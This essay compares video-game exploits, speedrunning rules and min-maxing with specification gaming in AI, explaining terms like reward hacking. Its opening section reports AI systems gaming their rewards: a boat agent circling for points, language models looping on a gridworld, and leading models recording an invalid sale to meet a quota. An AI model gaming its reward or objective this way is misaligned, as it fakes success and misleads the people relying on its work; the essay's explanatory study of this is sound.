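# Player exploits, min-maxing and speedrunning compared with specification gaming by AI

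## What specification gaming is, and why games show it clearly

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome its author intended. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where it describes programs that score well on a task without doing what their designers wanted. Video game players do something that looks very similar when they find a way to win or score points that the game's makers never intended. The resemblance matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because far more people have exploited a game than have trained an AI system. If the two activities are alike, many people already have first-hand knowledge of one of the field's central problems.

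The standard AI example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing browser game. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game, however, gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal set of tests for racing games, assuming that a high score would go with a good race, and it trained the program to raise the score.

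The assumption failed. The course includes an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them down. The trained boat circled this lagoon repeatedly, timing each lap to reach the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and travelled the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, because it could earn points without finishing. On average, it scored 20 per cent more than human players, and more than any boat could have scored by completing the course in the ordinary way.

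This happened ten years ago, and the systems of 2016 are now obsolete. But writers still use the boat as an example, including Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*, because someone new to the field can immediately see what the boat was collecting and what it was failing to do.

### How a number shapes behaviour

OpenAI trained the boat by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The program that learns is called the agent. At each moment, the agent receives a description of its situation (for the boat, the pixels on the screen), takes an action (a key press) and gets back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar situations.

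At the start of training, the agent's policy is close to random. *Universe* (2016), which announced the software OpenAI used for its boat experiments, describes agents that "twitch randomly" for tens of millions of attempts, gradually coming to favour whatever happened to earn reward. In CoastRunners, the process probably went roughly like this. An early boat, moving almost at random, hits a target and the score rises, so the key presses that came before the hit become a little more likely. A later boat strays into the lagoon, hits a target, circles back and hits it again. From then on, each small improvement in timing earns a few more points, which a boat gives up if it leaves for the finish line.

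The goal of training is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step (in practice, later rewards often count for somewhat less). The sum includes only rewards, so what the designers wanted counts only if the rewards reflect it.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the boat race on a small grid and gave it two scoring rules. The first is the reward, which the agent receives. It gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point at every step. The second, which they call the performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want, which is clockwise motion round the track minus anticlockwise motion, over 100 steps. A boat that repeatedly steps onto an arrow tile and back off it enters the tile about 50 times, so it gains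 about 150 points and loses 100. A boat that keeps sailing clockwise round the track also ends up with 50, so the two earn the same reward even though the first has made no progress. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on this version of the race, and both moved back and forth instead of completing it.

On the toy grid, looping scores the same as driving the intended lap, so an agent could settle on either. In CoastRunners, looping scored higher, so an agent that got better at raising its score became less likely to finish the race.

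The problem also appears in systems newer than the algorithms of 2017. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grid into text and gave it to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. This contrast is weaker evidence of specification gaming than it may seem, because the prompts described neither the objective nor the rewards, and GPT-5-mini collected less of the visible reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking (9.4 against 24.1). The stronger evidence is that smaller Qwen models converged on stepping back and forth when Çağatan and Zhao trained them on the visible reward. In the two largest of these, the visible reward rose to about 22 while the hidden measure ended near zero, and neither model had shown such a gap before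 training.

### What the terms cover

The definition at the head of this section follows Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind. Their own examples begin with people. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and gets exactly that, dinner included. A student whose reward depends on correct homework copies the answers from another student and learns nothing. Specification gaming, then, needs no computer. It needs an objective that somebody has put into words or numbers, and a way of meeting it that misses the point. (By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had also collected around 60 examples from AI.)

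"Reward hacking" is the older of the two phrases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases where the objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers now use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to the exploitation of any evaluation, even after training has ended. Dharna and colleagues treat the two phrases as synonyms. It is more useful to keep "specification gaming" as the broad term and reserve "reward hacking" for cases that exploit the score used to train or grade an AI system. Under these definitions, the boat is an example of both, while the copying student is an example only of specification gaming.

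The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable if some change of policy raises its expected total but lowers the expected total of the true reward, the one the designers care about. Switching from finishing the race to circling the lagoon is such a change. The textbook adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

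Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the score from gaps in the environment, such as a bug in a simulator. Fixing a flawed score means changing what is rewarded, while fixing a gap means changing the world the agent acts in. They also admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and CoastRunners is an example. Rewarding targets along a route is a sensible way to get an agent to follow the route, but it fails when the targets come back and there is a quiet place to wait for them. With no lagoon, or with the targets in other places, the same score would probably not have led the boat to circle endlessly.

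Krakovna and colleagues blame reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal as well as for reaching it. (Here the game's makers had placed the targets, and OpenAI adopted the game's score as the reward.) In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a condition under which shaping is safe. The designer assigns every situation a value Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and at each step gives the agent a reward equal to the change, Φ(new) − Φ(old). Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, any path that returns to its starting point then earns no shaping reward in total, because the gains and losses cancel. The targets in the lagoon didn't meet this condition, because the agent gained points on every circuit and never lost them.

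All of these definitions depend on what somebody intended, though the formal one does so only implicitly, through its "true" reward. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made an unconventional move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that helped it win. Another agent, trained to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. Both agents scored well in a surprising way. Krakovna and colleagues place the two solutions at opposite ends of one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way of telling such solutions apart. The search that found the flipped block was no worse than the one that found the Go move, but nobody wanted an upside-down block, while AlphaGo's designers wanted only for it to win.

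A researcher testing whether an algorithm can maximise a given score can therefore treat a loophole as being as good as any other solution, and finding it as a sign of strength. The same behaviour is a failure for a researcher who wants the blocks stacked, and a better algorithm may make it worse, because it can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

### Why games make the gap easy to see

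Games already keep a score, which researchers can use as the reward for a learning agent. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which turned Atari games into a standard test for such agents, typically set the reward at each step to the change in score from one frame to the next. It could also run the games at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times their normal speed, which suits a method that needs millions of attempts. Browser games each store their score differently, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read it off the screen. In both cases, researchers used the score because it was available and convenient, without writing out what playing the game well consists of.

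It isn't always possible to reward the real goal directly. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, asks the player to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that an agent rewarded for nothing else would learn nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises as the player kills monsters, gathers gold and descends. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels to kill monsters and didn't try to get the amulet. The boat was not an isolated case either. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), which announced the release of over 1,000 games for research, mentions numerous games in which agents farmed points instead of completing the mission. In two of them, Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the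 characters moved in endless loops.

These scores mislead because the purpose of a game is mostly not written into its program. The program moves the boats, detects collisions and adds points. People know from other races that the aim is to win, so the makers of CoastRunners could rely on that knowledge without building it into the score. Every task has a purpose that is partly unstated in this way, but outside games it can be harder to see when that purpose is not being met. Anyone watching CoastRunners soon notices that a burning boat going in circles is not racing. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts its eyes. An owner who looked only at the robot's reports might take some time to notice.

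Evidence suggests that specification gaming would persist even with measures more careful than crude arcade scores. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues put recent language models into eight settings that offered a high score for an unwanted action, including a sales job in which the model could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested took such actions at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and in each pair the rate rose, by between 32 and 170 per cent. Games remain the place where an onlooker can check for the problem without expert help.

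### The player and the boat

A person playing CoastRunners uses the same program as the agent, and can enter the same lagoon and earn the same points for hitting its targets. A player who cares about the points may well end up circling too, and players of other games have gone much further, especially speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the least time. Amodei and colleagues had noticed the connection by 2016. To show that an agent might in principle break out of its task altogether, they cited a 2014 run of Super Mario World, which people had made with software tools, where prepared inputs made the game execute arbitrary code.

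Yet a human player knows that there is a race. OpenAI's suggested fixes for the boat would supply this knowledge from outside, by having the agent imitate human players, learn from human judgements of its play, or train on many similar games until it picks up a "common sense" idea of what such games are for. The 2016 agent had none of this help. Amodei and colleagues write of a comparable case that, for the agent, the loophole "is not a bug, but simply how the environment works". Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth on one tile is a less valid way of earning reward than going round the track. They grant that grading an agent on a rule it never sees can look unfair, but reply that real tasks are likely to be unfair in the same way. A human player can see that circling the lagoon is not racing, and may do it anyway for the points or for fun.

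Is a player who exploits a game doing what the boat did, and does the experience teach the player what reward hacking is? The two questions could have different answers. A player might follow the boat's exact course for the same score and still learn nothing about how training produces a policy that circles. Or the player's reasons might differ from anything in the boat, but the experience might still give the player a good sense of where to look for similar exploits.

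## Glitches, exploits and cheating: how they differ

Players would call the boat's circling in CoastRunners an exploit, because the targets and points worked as the game's designers had planned. They distinguish exploits from glitches, in which the program does something its designers did not intend, such as letting a character pass through a solid wall. Both are unintended strategies, a term used here for any way of succeeding that the designers did not intend. Intended play is the way of playing the designers had in mind, whether or not the program enforces it.

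The difference matters to speedrunners because they compete under rules they set themselves. Each set of rules defines a category with its own leaderboard. In any%, the runner may reach the end by any route. A glitchless category bans glitches, so runners have to agree on what counts as one.

In their rules for *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a 1998 Nintendo adventure game, speedrunners acknowledge that an exact definition is hard to give, so the players voted on a list of techniques instead. In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand looked for a principle that could replace the vote, starting from a video by the YouTuber EZScape. On this account, an exploit is an intended mechanic with an unintended result, while in a glitch the mechanic is unintended too. A mechanic is anything the game lets a character do or does to the character, such as a jump, an explosion or what happens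 after death.

Much of what people call cheating in video games involves cheat codes or hacks. A cheat code is a secret input that the makers built into the program, for instance to let the player start at a later level or become invulnerable, so they intended both the mechanic and its result. A hack changes the program, or its working memory, from outside. In *Solving the Puzzle of Cheating in Video Games*, Horn (2025) recalls that the Game Genie, a device into which players plugged a Nintendo cartridge, did this to the first Zelda game with codes for invincibility and endless bombs.

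A glitch and a hack can produce the same event. Hemmingsen's *Code is Law* (2020), a philosophical paper on speedrunning, describes one player who finds a way to slip through a wall and another who types in a command that lets the character through. Speedrunners accept the slip but reject the command. Some glitches come very close to hacking. Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* describes a run of Pokémon Yellow in which the player corrupts the save system to rewrite the game's memory. The hero then leaves his house and arrives in the hall of fame, with no Pokémon and a playing time of 0:00. This still counts as a glitched run, presumably because the player started from the program as Nintendo sold it.

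### Four cases from Zelda

Link moves faster backwards than forwards in Ocarina of Time, so speedrunners cross open ground backwards. This is an exploit by the definitions above, because the designers clearly meant him to be able to walk backwards and nothing malfunctions when he does.

Dying on purpose also uses a mechanic that works as designed for something the designers did not intend. When Link dies, the game revives him at one of several fixed places, so a runner with a long walk ahead may kill him to skip it. Runners call this a deathwarp. They use lava damage in a similar way. In the Fire Temple, one of the game's dungeons, the player is expected to jump between platforms above a floor of lava, but in some rooms it is quicker to run straight across the lava and lose a little health.

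In *The Wind Waker*, a later Zelda game, Link can survive his health falling to zero if he picks up a heart, which heals him, before the game registers his death. This looks like a glitch because having no health is supposed to kill him.

The definitions sort these cases sensibly, but the results depend on how narrowly one describes the mechanic. Picking up a heart is an intended mechanic, but picking one up at zero health is not. It is also unclear whether Nintendo's designers chose to make Link faster backwards. If they simply never compared the two speeds, his backward speed is itself an unintended mechanic, and walking backwards to go faster becomes a glitch. Nothing in the program shows which features its makers chose and which they overlooked. Krakovna and colleagues had the same difficulty distinguishing a brilliant Go move from a flipped Lego block.

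### Penalties taken on purpose

A basketball team that is losing in the last minute may foul an opponent deliberately, because stopping the clock is worth conceding free throws. Philosophers of sport call this a strategic foul. Ricksand follows one of them, Warren Fraleigh, in distinguishing it from cheating. A cheat breaks a rule and tries to avoid detection, while a player who commits a strategic foul expects the referee to see it.

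In a video game, the program enforces the rules as a referee would. A deathwarp depends on this, because the game moves Link only once it registers that he has died. Someone who runs across the lava likewise accepts the lost health. The heart trick in The Wind Waker works only if the game fails to detect the death in time, and Ricksand classes it as cheating in Fraleigh's sense. He says the same of walking through walls, where the player looks for gaps in the check that keeps characters out of solid objects. This comparison has an advantage over the definitions of glitch and exploit, because anyone who knows how the program works can find out whether a trick relies on one of its checks or evades it, without knowing what the designers intended.

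The comparison with fouls fits only some exploits, though. Walking backwards carries no penalty, so it isn't a foul. In Ocarina of Time, players can reach some high ledges with a well-aimed jump that the designers evidently didn't expect, and the jump breaks no rule and carries no penalty. Ricksand concedes that many exploits are like this.

Some philosophers object that strategic fouls turn a basketball match into a test of free throws rather than of the passing and dribbling the sport exists to test. This objection is weak against speedrunners, who set out to test different skills from those of an ordinary player. But a rule that admitted only skilful techniques would exclude too much. In the action game *Devil May Cry*, an item called Holy Water kills every enemy on the screen. Using it takes no skill, but it is an ordinary part of the game. A rule that admitted only techniques that are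 exciting to watch would have the same problem, since one glitch in *The Wind Waker* requires the player to crouch and stand up 70 times in a row.

### Three theories of rules

Ricksand then tries three general theories of what a game's rules are, to see whether any can be used to decide what is allowed in a glitchless run.

Formalists hold that a game is nothing more than its rules, so anyone who breaks them has stopped playing. In a video game, it is hard to say where the rules are. If they are the code, the player cannot break them. Scully-Blaker argues along these lines, distinguishing a game's implicit rules, which players assume from its fictional world, from its explicit rules, which are what the program permits. Players of Ocarina of Time assume that Link can't pass through a closed door, but the program lets him through the Door of Time if the player times a sideways hop correctly.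 On this view a speedrunner breaks only implicit rules, because "explicit rules cannot be broken". That may be a good defence of speedrunning against the charge of cheating, but it doesn't help in writing the rules of a glitchless category. The code permits the deathwarp, the hop through the door and any cheat codes in the program, so a formalist who equates the rules with the code has no basis for treating them differently.

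Conventionalists add the players' shared understandings to the written rules, which fits how speedrunning works. Speedrunners can agree to allow the deathwarp but forbid the hop and cheat codes, and they can decide how much of the game a runner must complete. Ricksand objects that they could have agreed otherwise. If the players vote next month to permit a technique, a run that is invalid today could become a world record, and a conventionalist can't say that either vote was a mistake. How serious this objection is depends on what the rules are for. Runners who want only a fair contest can use an arbitrary list of rules, as long as everyone knows it in advance, but the list won't settle whether to allow a trick discovered later.

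Interpretivists look for the principles that best make sense of a game, including the abilities it is supposed to test. They can justify excluding cheat codes, because a code for invincibility removes the test in a game about avoiding damage. But the best interpretation of Ocarina of Time is surely not that the player should finish it as fast as possible, so an interpretivist who takes the game as a whole may have to reject speedrunning altogether. Ricksand considers a milder version, in which runners may aim for speed but must use each mechanic as an ordinary player would. This excludes glitches. It also excludes the deathwarp and the run across the lava, since death and burns are punishments in ordinary play.

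What remains is close to what Scully-Blaker calls a finesse run, in which the runner plays like an extreme version of the designers' ideal player and uses no game-breaking glitches. An example is a run of Super Mario Bros. that took just under five minutes. Scully-Blaker contrasts this with a deconstructive run, in which the player uses glitches to break the scripted sequence of events and may skip hours of play. One player finished Super Mario 64 this way with none of the 70 stars it normally requires. Ricksand points out that a deathwarp fits neither type, because an ideal player does not die on purpose and the program has not malfunctioned.

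His own proposal is that a glitchless run may include a technique if and only if using it does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. In Hyrule, Link's world, an exploding bomb throws back anyone who stands near it. Runners may therefore jump from a ledge with a lit bomb and let the blast carry Link further, even though a sensible hero would not travel that way. They may also visit the dungeons in the wrong order, since no law of nature in Hyrule fixes the order. Cheat codes are not allowed, because nothing in the story makes Link invulnerable.

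Unlike the voters' list, the proposal gives reasons, but it has drawbacks, several of which Ricksand accepts. It would disqualify many existing runs and does not apply to abstract games, which have no fictional world. It also leaves hard cases. Hyrule is full of magic, and in one dungeon Link has to walk through walls that look solid, so an enthusiast could claim that every glitch is a spell. Ricksand replies that players should not add anything to the fiction that the game does not license. The deathwarp seems a harder case than he allows, because few players would say that people who die in Hyrule wake up somewhere else.

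### Code as physics

Hemmingsen denies that the code contains any rules, so there are none to search for. On this view, a speedrun is a new game that players have invented, with the old one as its setting. The code determines what is possible, as gravity does in the high jump, and the runners decide what is permissible. *On Digital Cheating* (2016), a short essay, makes a related point about ordinary play by comparing soccer with a soccer video game. It argues that only an agreement stops a footballer from picking up the ball and running with it, whereas video games mostly work by making some actions possible and others impossible.

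Hemmingsen's best illustration is the Fosbury Flop. High jumpers cleared the bar in other ways until Dick Fosbury went over it backwards, and his technique was so much better that serious competitors had to adopt it. Fosbury broke no rule of the high jump. He used the laws of physics in a way nobody had expected, and Hemmingsen thinks a speedrunner who slips through a wall does the same.

Hemmingsen argues that slipping through a wall in a game seems like leaving a running track and rejoining it near the finish only because game physics is so loose. Programmers write code that works well enough as long as players stay within the expected bounds, but outside those bounds the effects can be enormous. A new technique may skip half of a video game, far more than the few centimetres gained by one in athletics, but the size of the gain doesn't show that anyone has broken a rule.

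The philosopher Bernard Suits argued that playing a game always involves using less than the most efficient means. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but uses clubs because without some such restriction there would be no golf. Suits used the term "lusory attitude" for accepting these restrictions because they make the game possible. If a speedrun allows everything the program permits, it may seem to have no rules left and so no longer be a game.

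Speedrunners have this attitude, in Hemmingsen's view, although they try to go as fast as they can. The quickest way to reach a game's final scene is to alter the program so that it loads the scene at once, but runners insist on getting there through the controller. Their communities forbid changes to the code and hardware, including controllers that press a button rapidly and automatically. Runners of Ocarina of Time may not even tilt the cartridge in the console, which can make Link glitch in useful ways. Speedrunners also may not deceive the judges, for example by splicing pieces of several runs into one.

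The AI steering the boat in CoastRunners also used only the game's controls, but key presses were the only actions available to it. It had not agreed to follow a rule, as the golfer does by using a club instead of picking up the ball.

### Why runners refuse cheat codes

Speedrunners also forbid cheat codes. This is hard to explain if a game's code is its physics, because a cheat code is already in the program and using it doesn't change the program's code. In *Grand Theft Auto IV*, a player can dial a secret number on the character's mobile phone to restore health, armour and ammunition. The game's speedrunning rules forbid this in every category, including those that allow glitches. Yet runners of *Ocarina of Time* may use a glitch called Infinite Sword, which makes Link effectively invincible. Runners of *Sonic the Hedgehog* may not use the level-select code, but they may use glitches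 that carry Sonic from near the start of some levels to the end.

Hemmingsen rejects two explanations. The first is that cheat codes lie outside the game, since players enter the Sonic code before the game proper begins. But the telephone number cheat in Grand Theft Auto IV works during play, and runners of many games may save and restart the console in the middle of a run. The second is that cheat codes remove the need for skill, but the glitches that runners accept do so to the same degree.

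Hemmingsen's preferred explanation is subversion, which means playing a game contrary to the designers' intentions or without regard for them. Using a glitch to skip a level is subversive, but using a cheat code to skip it is not, because the designers provided the code for that purpose. Hemmingsen compares speedrunning with parkour, the sport of climbing and vaulting through a city. A purpose-built parkour course would miss the point, however much skill it took. On this view, subversion is the most basic value of speedrunning, followed by shared knowledge of the game and then skill.

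This explains the cases above but fits others less well. Super Mario Bros. has Warp Zones, hidden rooms that take Mario directly to a later part of the game. The designers included them so that players could skip levels, and the run that Scully-Blaker cites as a model of finesse uses them. A Warp Zone and a level-select code have much the same effect, and both are deliberate, yet runners accept Warp Zones in one game and refuse level-select codes in another. Holy Water in Devil May Cry is similar, since the designers deliberately provided it and it removes most of the challenge. Hemmingsen could reply that the designers meant these things as part of intended play and cheat codes as an escape from it. That seems right, but then the runners are respecting the designers' own boundary between playing and not playing, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are subversive.

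The definition of subversion is also too wide. If disregarding the designers' intentions is enough, a runner who uses a cheat code to set a record may also be subversive, because the designers are unlikely to have included the code for that purpose. To exclude cheat codes, Hemmingsen has to mean that a trick must go against what the designers wanted. Runners would then need to know what that was, and Horn doubts that anyone can, because hundreds of people may work on a game for years without sharing one idea of how to play it.

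Designers may even hope that players will surprise them. In one puzzle in the Zelda game *Breath of the Wild*, players tilt the controller to steer a ball through a maze. Some players turned the controller upside down, which flipped the maze over so that the ball no longer had to go through it. Horn quotes the series producer, Eiji Aonuma, as delighted by such solutions. It is hard to say whether the players went against his intentions or fulfilled them.

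Hemmingsen's theory would face another difficulty if Nintendo revealed that it had left the gap at the Door of Time on purpose. Hemmingsen suggests in a note that an intended glitch would be more of a cheat than a true glitch, which implies that runners should stop using the gap. Yet it would be surprising if they erased years of leaderboard results because of an announcement. Ricksand sees the same problem for his own theory and avoids it by asking what a hypothetical designer would have intended, judging from the game alone. By that standard, the gap would still be a glitch whatever Nintendo announced.

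Subversion probably describes what many runners enjoy better than it explains their rules. Suits offers a plainer explanation. Runners refuse cheat codes for the same reason golfers refuse to carry the ball, which is that they prefer the resulting contest. They could have drawn the boundary elsewhere. A learning agent rewarded for finishing quickly would have no such preference, and if it could enter the level-select code, training would presumably favour the code as readily as any glitch.

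### Where players draw the line

In *Gaining Advantage* (2005), the games scholar Mia Consalvo drew on in-depth interviews with 24 players and an open-ended survey of 50 more, and let the players define cheating themselves. She reports in *There is No Magic Circle* (2009) that they disagreed about what cheating was and when it was acceptable. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) sort the opinions into three levels of strictness. Purists refuse all information from outside the game, though some make an exception when they are stuck. A middle group accepts a printed guide or a friend's advice but not cheat codes or changes to the program. The most relaxed players object only to what affects other people, on the principle that "one cannot cheat the computer".

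In *Rule Sets, Cheating, and Magic Circles*, Consalvo (2005) found that many players defined cheating strictly but freely broke their own rules, usually with a justification. One woman used cheat codes only after finishing a game without them, and one man said he cheated against others only because everyone was doing it and they all knew. In *Cheating Is Good for You*, Consalvo (2006) reports that being stuck was by far the most common reason to cheat. Other players wanted to enjoy unlimited power for a while, or were bored and wanted to see the ending, and a few liked to crush other people.

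Horn defends the relaxed position by arguing that cheating means gaining an unfair advantage over somebody, and a person who plays alone has nobody to gain it over. On this view, someone who uses a glitch to get the best sword early is playing a different game. The philosopher S. K. Wertz disagrees, holding that such players rob themselves of the pride and the measure of skill that the rules would have given them. Several of Consalvo's players said that cheating took away their sense of accomplishment, so the loss appears to be real whether or not one calls it cheating.

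Horn's argument applies differently once people compare results. A player alone with a Ms. Pac-Man machine can't cheat unless they are competing for the high score. The same distinction applies to speedruns, most of which are of single-player games. Using a glitch to pass through a wall is harmless at home and legitimate in any%. In a glitchless category, it is cheating if the runner hides it, because the other runners have given up glitches and rely on everyone else to do the same.

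*Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) reports opinions that fit this pattern. Backus interviewed six experienced players for 30 to 60 minutes each and watched recordings of two livestreams. The interviewees condemned using bugs against other players, especially in tournaments with prize money. They did not object to speedrunners, and one said "you are just breaking the game for your own fun". They also found unexpected bugs funny when with other people, until the same bug kept coming back.

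The study is too small to show how common any of these opinions is. If 61 per cent of all players held a certain view, six players picked at random would all hold it about one time in twenty, so a large minority of players could disagree even if all six interviewees agreed. Backus also did not pick the interviewees at random. They were acquaintances or friends of acquaintances, all graduate students of about the same age in one university department. Both livestreams came from a single streamer whose online community Backus belongs to, and they showed friends laughing at bugs, not players using them to beat a rival. The interviews do establish that some players condemn an exploit in one setting and enjoy it in another. Consalvo's larger group disagreed about much more, which suggests that the six seemed to agree partly because they were so alike.

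## Min-maxing and strategies that spoil the game

Players can spoil a game for themselves without cheating, by playing so efficiently that it stops being fun. Soren Johnson, a designer on the Civilization series of strategy games, described the problem in *Water Finds a Crack* (2011), a column for the magazine Game Developer. In his view, many players can't help treating a game as an optimisation problem. They look for the most reward at the least risk, and if the rules allow it they "will optimize the fun out of a game". The title was a saying on the Civilization team, meaning that players will find any hole in a design and use it repeatedly.

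### Trading weakness for strength

Min-maxing means building a character and playing for the highest measurable return, at the expense of everything else. The word comes from tabletop role-playing games, in which each player plays one character and a game master runs the rest of the world. In some of these games, players create a character by dividing a fixed number of points among attributes such as strength or charm, and can set one attribute low to raise another. In *Defining, Min-Maxer, Munchkin, Optimizer, Powergamer*, a thread on the games publisher Paizo's forum, players trace the term to two such systems, GURPS and Hero System. They are relying on memory, but their account explains the name, because the player minimises what the character will seldom use in order to maximise what it will use all the time. Dictionary.com's entry for *min-max* dates the word to 2005–10, which is probably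 too late, as both systems go back to the 1980s. The "power gamer", a player who wants the strongest possible character, also goes back to the 1980s, according to The Alexandrian's *Why Power Gamers?* (2023).

A player with 20 points to divide among strength, toughness, wits and charm could put 5 into each. A min-maxer puts 10 into strength, 10 into toughness and nothing into the other two. If the story is a series of fights, the min-maxed character is better than the balanced one at everything that happens. If it includes an audience with a suspicious king, the min-maxed character will struggle. One contributor to the Paizo thread notes that such characters cause problems for game masters who are unwilling or unable to target the weakness. A video game has no game master to add a scene that does so, so a player who learns which attributes the program never tests can neglect them without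 any disadvantage.

Min-maxing can produce a weak character. Arkenstone Publishing's *Point-buy Play and Design* points out that a player may put every point into one trait that matters less than they think, and end up with a "laughably dysfunctional" character.

### Skilled play, dominant strategies and degenerate ones

Skilled players also try to get the best result, so efficiency alone doesn't spoil a game. A chess player has to look for the strongest move again after every reply, because it keeps changing. Johnson thinks design works best when a decision is right in some circumstances and wrong in others, with a wide grey area in between. Skill is then largely the ability to judge the circumstances.

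When a strategy is dominant, players no longer need to judge which option suits the situation. In game theory, a strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the other players do. Johnson uses the term for a strategy that beats the alternatives under all conditions, and his example is the "tank-mage" of Ultima Online, an early online role-playing game. A tank absorbs damage, and a mage deals it with spells. Certain hybrid characters could do both because they could wear heavy armour and cast powerful spells, and they displaced most other kinds of character. Unlike the warrior with no charm, who had a weakness, the tank-mage combined two strengths that the designers presumably meant players to choose between. According to Johnson, almost every large online role-playing game has had some version of the tank-mage.

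A degenerate strategy wins so reliably or safely that players ignore the other choices the designers meant the game to offer. Johnson applies the phrase to ways of playing that yield small, steady rewards for little or no risk. A degenerate strategy doesn't have to be dominant, or best by every measure. Players may settle on a slow, safe method and stop doing anything else, even if a bolder one earns more per hour.

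An endless supply of a reward does not necessarily spoil a game. In Super Mario Bros., a player can collect one extra life after another by bouncing a turtle shell against a staircase. Johnson says the developers included this on purpose. The trick takes some dexterity and little time, and the player still has to get through the levels, though extra lives make them more forgiving.

### Fifty cities or five

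In Civilization, each player builds an empire turn by turn. A city's citizens work the surrounding map tiles, one tile per citizen, to produce food, goods and money. Every city also works the tile it stands on, without needing a citizen to do so. A city with 2 citizens therefore works 3 tiles, and a city with 20 works 21.

With 100 citizens, a player could have any of these empires:

| Cities | Citizens in each | Tiles worked | Tiles per citizen |
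|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 105 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 2 | 150 | 1.50 |

In general, P citizens in k cities work P + k tiles. Every row has the same number of citizens, so each additional city adds one tile. Fifty small cities work 43 per cent more land than five large ones. They also collect more of the other bonuses that the early games gave to each city regardless of its size. Players called the strategy "infinite city sleaze".

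The calculation leaves out what it takes to found 45 more cities, so it does not prove by itself that the small cities are better. But Johnson reports that the strategy made even the highest difficulty levels trivially easy, which suggests that the omission doesn't matter. He also reports that running a hundred cities was a nightmare. Suppose each city needs ten seconds of attention per turn. Five cities then take less than a minute per turn and fifty take more than eight minutes, in a game that lasts hundreds of turns.

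The tedious option wins because the player pays for it with something outside the game. Land, food and money all appear in the rules, so the designers could balance them against one another. The player's time does not appear there, and a plan that costs eight minutes a turn and gains 45 tiles is, by the rules, simply a gain of 45 tiles. (For Civilization IV the designers added a cost inside the game, a maintenance charge that rose with the number of cities.)

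This is an exploit rather than a glitch because the free tile worked as designed, but the designers had not meant players to cover the map with villages to collect it.

### Paying in time

Johnson's other examples follow the same pattern. In Civilization III, cutting down a forest gave the nearest city 10 units of production, and later in the game workers could replant forests. Players who wanted to play as well as possible therefore had a reason to keep a worker on every tile of their empire, repeatedly planting and felling forests. This gave endless production, but Johnson calls the process mind-numbing.

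In Morrowind, a single-player role-playing game, a character gets better at a skill by using it. This is sensible for running, but the game counted any running as practice, even into a wall. Players spent hours running into walls to raise Athletics, or jumping on the spot to raise Acrobatics, which was duller than adventuring but safer and sure to work. Similarly, OpenAI's boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

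The gains from min-maxing can be tiny. Research in Civilization III accumulates in units called beakers. If writing requires 100 beakers, an empire that makes 20 a turn gets it in five turns. An empire that makes 21 also needs five turns, and the game discards the 5 extra beakers. Players realised that they could lower their research on the last turn and take the difference as gold. This saves less than 5 per cent of the research, but food and production had the same flaw, so a careful player had a reason to visit every city on every turn and rearrange its citizens. Johnson admits that the rearranging was a fairly interesting game in itself. But it made the main game very slow, and in multiplayer games anyone who didn't do it would fall behind.

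### Why players carry on

Johnson writes that the players who built too many cities were always aware of breaking the game "but often simply couldn't stop themselves". He gives no figures and relies on his experience as a designer with his own players. Still, his account is specific enough to need explaining, especially since nobody forces a person playing alone to found a fiftieth city.

Part of his explanation is that a player cannot forget an exploit. Once it is discovered, building large cities, which used to be the normal way to play, means giving up an advantage on purpose. A commenter on the column described this happening in Alpha Centauri, a related strategy game. One faction's aircraft could stay in the air forever, so they could starve a rival's cities by destroying all the farms and mines around them. After discovering this, the commenter could no longer play that faction.

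Players do give up advantages on purpose, as Suits's golfer does by not carrying the ball to the hole. But all golfers follow that rule, and it is clear what would break it. A Civilization player who wants to avoid the sleaze has to invent a rule, and there is no obvious place to draw the line, because the sixteenth city brings one more tile just as the sixth did.

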